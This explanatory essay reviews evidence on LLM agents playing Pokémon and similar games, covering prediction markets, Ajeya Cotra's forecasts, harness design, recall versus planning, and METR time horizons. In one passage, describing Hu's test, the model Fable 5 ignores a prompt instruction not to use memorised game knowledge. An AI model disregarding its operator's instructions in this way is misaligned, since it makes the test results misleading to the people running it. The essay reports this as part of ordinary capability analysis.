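Manifold says that its forecasts are on average within four percentage points of the true probability, but this sitewide average is weak evidence of accuracy in a market with a handful of traders. Even the "Pokèmon Master" market, with 84 traders, was easy to move. A single purchase of 1,000 mana, the amount Manifold offers new users, raised its price from 79% to 85%. The market's most successful trader made a profit of 882 mana, a small reward for studying the harnesses closely.

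Some bets also depended on wording. In the market on Claude's fourth run, someone staked about 1,000 mana on Claude using the move Dig aboard a ship, and only then asked whether using it in battle counted. The market's creator had meant only use outside battle but had not written that down. Later the stream went down for several days, and the creator had to infer some results from where Claude was in the game when the stream came back.

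These prices are best read as rough guesses by a few attentive viewers, so a difference between, say, 4% and 10% means very little. The comments are more useful because people with a stake in the result went through the harnesses part by part and explained what they would accept.

### Did anyone forecast a win without game-specific help?

No Manifold market seems to have required an agent to win from screenshots alone, or without parts built for the game. The strictest rule that traders used for finishing the game appears to be Sketchy's, which allowed only "minimal" assistance.

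Manifold's *When will a Claude model think faster than its Pokemon character can take steps?* has stricter rules about tools. Claude has to press the buttons for each step itself, without the navigator, and see at least one new picture per step. It has to play fast enough but does not have to finish the game. In March 2026, 15 traders put the chance of this happening at 5% by June 2026 and 54% by June 2028.

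When Anthropic announced in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had beaten FireRed from screenshots, there was apparently no market price to compare the result with. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased on the Fable 5*, Qingze called such a win, taken at face value, "a generational leap".

Ajeya Cotra made the closest thing to a forecast of an unaided win. In a January 2026 post for Planned Obsolescence, she listed five tasks that she thought AIs could not yet do but had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year. One was to match an ordinary ten-year-old at Pokémon, or at another video game of about the same difficulty. The model could have no special fine-tuning (extra training for the task) and "only a generic scaffold", with no more hand-holding than Claude had on its stream. The last two requirements do not quite fit together, because Claude's harness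 reads the game's memory and marks walkable tiles, so a harness could offer no more help than Claude's and still not be generic.

In August, Cotra scored this forecast as met, citing Claude Opus 4.7's win on Red and Fable 5's on FireRed. In Planned Obsolescence she used the word "falsified", by which she meant that AIs had now done the task.

Fable's run is much better evidence than Opus 4.7's. Opus 4.7 had the game-specific parts of Claude's harness, while Fable finished in about 50 hours with less help than Cotra's limit allowed, if Anthropic's description is accurate. However, the cost of Fable's run is unknown, and Cotra had written that in unclear cases the AI's budget should be similar to what a human would charge for the same task. She also did much of the scoring with Fable and OpenAI's Sol, so Fable helped judge a forecast about its own run, though whether a model has finished a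 game is a simpler question than most others on her list.

Her verdict seems right, but one correct forecast at 80% confidence is weak evidence of good forecasting. Cotra also forecast a harder feat, giving about a 20% chance that an AI would match a top player at Slay the Spire 2, a new card game, without having seen guides to it in training. By August this had not happened. Agents with a harness built for that game won six of ten attempts at the basic difficulty and none of 21 attempts two levels higher.

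## Does finishing the game show that an LLM can handle long tasks?

To finish Pokémon Red, an agent has to pursue a goal through thousands of decisions that depend on earlier ones, keep track of its progress and recover from its mistakes. This ability, called long-horizon competence, would also matter in a research project or a large programming job. Several models have now finished the game, but people still disagree about how much long-horizon competence they needed to do it. The harness, sheer repetition and walkthroughs in the training data may each explain part of their success.

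### The trend and the level

In early 2025, Julian Bradshaw argued in *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet played worse than a six-year-old would. By Bradshaw's estimate, it needed about 140 hours to earn three badges, while the average human finishes the whole game in 26. In one run, Claude spent 78 hours in Mt. Moon and later failed because it never worked out that it had to talk to a character called Bill. It kept walking in circles and complaining that the game might be broken. Bradshaw quotes a friend who blamed poor "executive function", meaning the ability to set priorities and manage several goals. For example, Claude could train its team or move forward, but not both at once. Bradshaw thought that reaching human-level AI within two years would require some new paradigm.

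One commenter replied that children get stuck in equally silly ways. At eight or nine, the commenter could not leave the first room of Pokémon Red, where Claude 3 Sonnet also failed, because the player has to stand on the mat and press down. Bradshaw answered that children are much better at getting unstuck, because they try new things and learn from their mistakes. The commenter conceded that "worse than a 9 year old" would have been hard to dispute. Bradshaw was probably right about the level. However, nobody seems to have tested a six-year-old under the same conditions, and the 26-hour average comes from a website that mostly attracts keen players.

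Optimists tended to accept that Claude played badly but expected the causes to be temporary. One wrote that Claude was overqualified for the game and that its only problem was forgetting what it had done a few minutes earlier, which did not sound hard to fix. Another found its play impressive because Anthropic had not trained it for anything similar. A sceptic objected that a general agent should cope with tasks it has not been trained on. Another commenter pointed out that training LLMs to use tools over many steps had only started to work in late 2024, and expected 2026 models to give the first reasonable picture of what such training could achieve.

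The wins of 2026 fit that last forecast well. Claude still forgets whatever has left its context window and is not in its notes or summaries, but it now keeps much better notes. *I replicated the vision only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, by the developer Qingze Hu, relates an example from an Anthropic post on harness design. After 14,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was stuck in the second town and had written 31 files that mostly transcribed events, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon. At the same step count, Claude Opus 4.6 had three badges, ten files sorted into directories, and a file of lessons from its own failures.

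Anthropic chose this example itself, and it compares only two runs, but viewers of the stream noticed a similar change. Opus 4.5 could usually repeat a route after writing it down, and it got through Mt. Moon in about 1,000 steps. 3.7 Sonnet spent 78 hours there, which would be nearly 20,000 steps at the stream's usual pace.

Opus 4.5 also noticed sooner when it was repeating itself, but it still spent four days, or about 8,000 steps, circling the fourth gym in search of an entrance. It knew that the move Cut was involved and tried to cut through the roof. It gave up and did other things for 13,000 steps, then came back and almost immediately found the tree it needed to cut.

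Bradshaw's doubt was about human-level AI, so finishing the game does not refute it. But the models that finished were still LLMs relying on notes and summaries, so finishing Pokémon, at least, did not require a new paradigm.

### Counting computation instead of hours

Ajeya Cotra, whose forecast compared AI with a ten-year-old, thinks computation is a fairer measure than time. In August 2026 she estimated that a child's brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second and that a frontier model uses perhaps 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token. From these estimates, she judged Claude significantly more efficient than a child at learning the game.

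She gave no token count for a full game, but her claim can be checked roughly. If a child needs 50 hours to finish the game, the child's brain performs 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations in that time, as much computation as the model uses to process 450 million tokens. In Hu's test of Claude Fable 5 on FireRed, a typical turn added about 1,070 tokens of input, and Fable wrote about 260 more. At that rate, Fable could take about 340,000 turns before using as much computation as the child. Hu expected a complete game to take tens of thousands of turns.

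Cotra's figures therefore support her claim, although both are very rough. The claim also depends on the software having stored the processed history between turns. If the model had to process all 20,000 tokens again each turn, it would reach the child's total after about 22,000 turns.

A bigger problem is that the comparison counts only the computation done during the game. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, a child's brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in its first ten years. Training a model takes about three times as much computation per token as running it, so the model passes the child's total after about 260 billion training tokens. Frontier models train on trillions, some of them from Pokémon walkthroughs. Leaving out training is reasonable if the question is how much computation a run takes. But Cotra is interested in how well a model learns during play, and Fable had learned much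 of the game before it started playing.

### Eyesight or reasoning?

Viewers disagree about whether Opus 4.6 got stuck in Victory Road because it could not see the floor switches or because it dismissed them as decoration.

The second explanation has better evidence, because Opus 4.6 often mentioned the odd-looking tile in its reasoning. It sometimes even thought of finding the switch before moving the boulder, but then a ladder or an open path distracted it. A child playing in the 1990s would not have known what the switches looked like either, but by that point in the game would remember what an item looks like and could tell that the tile wasn't one.

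Other failures suggest that what Claude notices depends on what it is looking for. In the Rocket Hideout, Opus 4.5 stood next to the arrow tiles that were its only way forward dozens of times, but noticed them fewer than five times, apparently because its goal lay in the opposite direction. While searching for the elevator, it mistook a grey wall for one. Near the fourth gym, it walked past the tree while looking for an open path, then spotted the tree minutes later, with no change in its vision, after giving up on the path.

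Claude's main problem in Pokémon may have been poor vision or a tendency to ignore evidence that doesn't fit its current theory. Poor vision would matter little in programming, where most of the information is text, but a programming agent that ignores evidence could overlook a line in an error log. Opus 4.5's weeks in Silph Co. suggest the second problem, because it believed that items on the ground were worthless and better vision would not have corrected that belief.

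Yet programmers were very impressed with Opus 4.5 while it was stuck in Victory Road. One reported getting a thousand lines of good code a day from it, with a person reading its notes and making small corrections. Nobody corrected Claude on the stream, where a false note could mislead it for days. Bradshaw's friend had guessed that one hint an hour would have taken 3.7 Sonnet about ten times further. So an agent can be very useful in supervised text work and still have the weakness that viewers saw in Victory Road.

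### Is a harness a crutch?

Hu argues that when a harness gives the model a lot of help, the results reflect the engineer's work as well as the model's ability. Of the nine open-source Pokémon harnesses Hu examined, only one gave the model nothing but screenshots. Some of the others were described as using only the screen but also read coordinates from the game's memory.

The opposing view is that companies will use models in the best harness they can build, with people helping, so what a model can do alone hardly matters. A follower of the Claude stream replied that law-school admission tests and driving tests allow very little help, even though lawyers later work in teams. Someone else answered that removing an LLM's harness may be more like testing a person with parts of the brain switched off.

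That comparison works for notes and summaries, which any long task needs and any employer could supply, but not for a boulder-puzzle solver, which a developer built because they had watched an agent fail at those puzzles. An employer with a new kind of task doesn't yet know where the agent will fail, so they can't build such a tool in advance.

According to Hu, Anthropic describes each part of a harness as an assumption about what Claude cannot do alone, and recommends testing those assumptions as models improve. On this view, a part can be both a crutch and a normal component until a better model makes it unnecessary.

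Good harnesses also make a large practical difference. In late 2025, GPT-5.1 finished Pokémon Crystal, a longer game than Red, in 108 hours with a map and good prompts. By then, Opus 4.5 had spent over 300 hours on Red with a plainer harness and was still in Silph Co. Someone who just wants a job done would care more about that difference than about which model is better without help.

### Does persistence count?

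One follower of Opus 4.5's run concluded that persistence is very effective, since Claude kept going for weeks until it stumbled on a solution, while a person with its weaknesses would have given up. Viewers often declared the run doomed and asked the developer to step in. Hu (2026), however, argues in *The Brave Wanderer* that bumping around at random always finishes an open-world game eventually, and that such a win would prove patience rather than intelligence.

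Hu's claim about random play is wrong if taken literally. Commenters under *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* noted that random button presses would not finish Pokémon Red in any time a human could observe, because the game has too many bottlenecks and a random player may throw away things it needs. Twitch Plays Pokémon, in which thousands of viewers sent commands at once, took more than 16 days even though most of those viewers were trying to win. Persistence only works if the agent's attempts are much better than random.

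Improving on a second attempt is a better sign of competence than finishing the game. Opus 4.7 used its notes to quickly solve several boulder puzzles again, and Opus 4.5 used its notes to find its way back to the Safari Zone. Both gained from experience, but Opus 4.5's eventual discovery of the Card Key looks like luck. Failed attempts also do little harm in Pokémon, whereas weeks of trial and error would be far less acceptable in a job where each mistake costs money.

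### Planning or recall?

Hu tested how much Fable 5 depends on what it remembers about Pokémon. Each turn, the harness gave Fable a screenshot and Fable's own notes, and accepted only button presses. Every 20 turns, it replaced the history with a summary. The prompt told Fable not to rely on memorised knowledge of the games. Each run stopped after 2,000 turns.

On a Chinese fan translation of FireRed, Fable won the first badge at turn 1,785, at a cost of $65.40. But at turn 78, it wrote in its notes that it should collect "Oak's Parcel" in the next town and bring it back, 141 turns before the game mentioned the item. Near the end of the run, it recognised a minor trainer from his opening line and tried to recall his team. The instruction in the prompt clearly had not stopped Fable from using what it already knew about the game.

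Hu then ran the same model and harness on *Pokémon Team Rocket Edition*, a fan-made game from January 2026 with few guides. The player joins the criminal gang that is the enemy in FireRed. *The Brave Wanderer* compares the two runs:

| Measure over 2,000 turns | FireRed | Fan-made game |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent human play time | 2.5–3 hours | 40–60 minutes |
| Text written by the model | 513,000 tokens | 921,000 tokens |
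| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Uses of the word "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Repeated conversations | 6 | 34 |
| Updates to notes | 68 | 66 |

Fable covered about a third as much of the game and reported being blocked 3.4 times as often. It still learned from experience. After losing to another recruit, it wrote a plan, trained its team and won the rematch. But it walked past a healing station at turn 456, and when a quest sent it there at turn 1,570, it went back to its base instead. Hu attributes this to difficulty turning pixels into a mental map and rules out memory. But Fable had described the building as resembling a healing station when it first saw it, so its later failure to connect the building with the quest looks at least partly like a failure of memory or note-taking.

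The comparison is suggestive, but it rests on one run of each game, and Hu admits that the warehouse maze at the start of the fan-made game is much harder than FireRed's first town. The "blocked" figure counts how often the model wrote that word, not how often it collided with something. Since Fable wrote 80% more text in the fan-made game, it used the word only about 1.9 times as often per token.

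Hu had also tried Crystal, where Fable failed to get past an early road in 763 turns, and took this as a sign that it remembered Crystal less precisely. But the failure may have had little to do with recall. *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models could recall the steps needed to progress in Crystal almost perfectly, as they could for Red. Fable also understood the ledges on that road but could not find a way around them.

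Recall cannot explain all of the progress since 2025 either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already recall the order of the gyms and much of the plot, but still got stuck after three badges. Later models recalled more details, such as the exit from Cerulean City, but they also became better at acting on what they recalled.

### Less familiar and more strategic games

Ashok and colleagues tested models on two obscure fan-made games, *Pokémon Brown* and *Pokémon Prism*. The models answered fewer than 30% of questions about how to progress in them. The paper's agent, which ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash, had tools for navigation, mapping and memory but received no facts about the games.

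On the first frame of Red, this agent planned to trigger the scene in which Professor Oak appears. Within 100 cycles it had a Pokémon, had beaten its rival and was bringing back the parcel. Then its memory failed, and it kept trying to choose another first Pokémon. It never got a Pokémon in Brown or Prism. In Brown, the player gets the first Pokémon in a neighbouring town, and the agent never left the starting town.

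These results support Hu's view that knowledge of the official games makes agents look better at planning than they are. They are weaker evidence about the strongest models, since Flash is a smaller one. The same limit applies to the paper's 500 short tasks across ten Game Boy games. Flash completed 49.3% of them, and the only other commercial models tested were GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku. Ashok and colleagues conclude that even frontier models cannot play through games like Pokémon without hand-made tools, but Fable 5's reported win in FireRed contradicts this.

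Slay the Spire, a card game in which players build a deck as they climb a tower, depends more on strategy than Pokémon Red does. Chen (2026) reports in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* that frontier models could barely beat the game a few months earlier and now win over 90% of games at the easiest setting. GPT-6 Astra won 98% at that setting. At the hardest setting it won only 17%, and the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, won 20%. Top humans win an estimated 85%.

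The models' training data probably included a lot about Slay the Spire, so the research institute Epoch AI also tested them on the game's 2026 sequel. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Astra won 35% of games at the sequel's hardest setting, against about 95% for top humans. That setting is easier than the original's hardest setting, so scores on the two games are not directly comparable. But a model that depended entirely on memorised guides should have done much worse. The results show that models can make good strategic decisions in a fairly new game. They are weak evidence of whether models can keep track of a goal for weeks, because a game of Slay the Spire is far shorter than Pokémon.

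The newest models may also be getting better at learning through practice. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten plays of Earthborne Rangers, a board game. Epoch AI chose a somewhat obscure game so that models would not already know it, and considers such learning a reasonable proxy for learning on the job. This kind of improvement is closer to what Cotra wanted to measure than a win in Pokémon Red, which has thousands of walkthroughs.

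### Why hours of Pokémon are not METR hours

The research organisation METR measures how well models handle long tasks more systematically. A model's "time horizon" is how long skilled humans take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. The average person finishes Pokémon Red in about 26 hours, so one might expect a model with a 26-hour time horizon to finish it about half the time.

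Finishing the game does not show that an LLM can handle long tasks. METR estimates a success rate from many separate tasks, whereas Pokémon is a single game in which an agent can retry almost every part and keep its progress. Fable's 50 hours in FireRed also can't be compared directly with a time horizon, because they measure how long the model played rather than how long a skilled person would need.

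Even among software tasks, a task that takes people longer is not always proportionally harder for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Agents also do substantially worse when METR judges their work as a whole instead of by an automatic test, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

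A Claude model can have a long time horizon and still progress slowly in Pokémon Red. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written after Cotra had joined METR, estimates Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. The same model spent months in Victory Road, a single cave.
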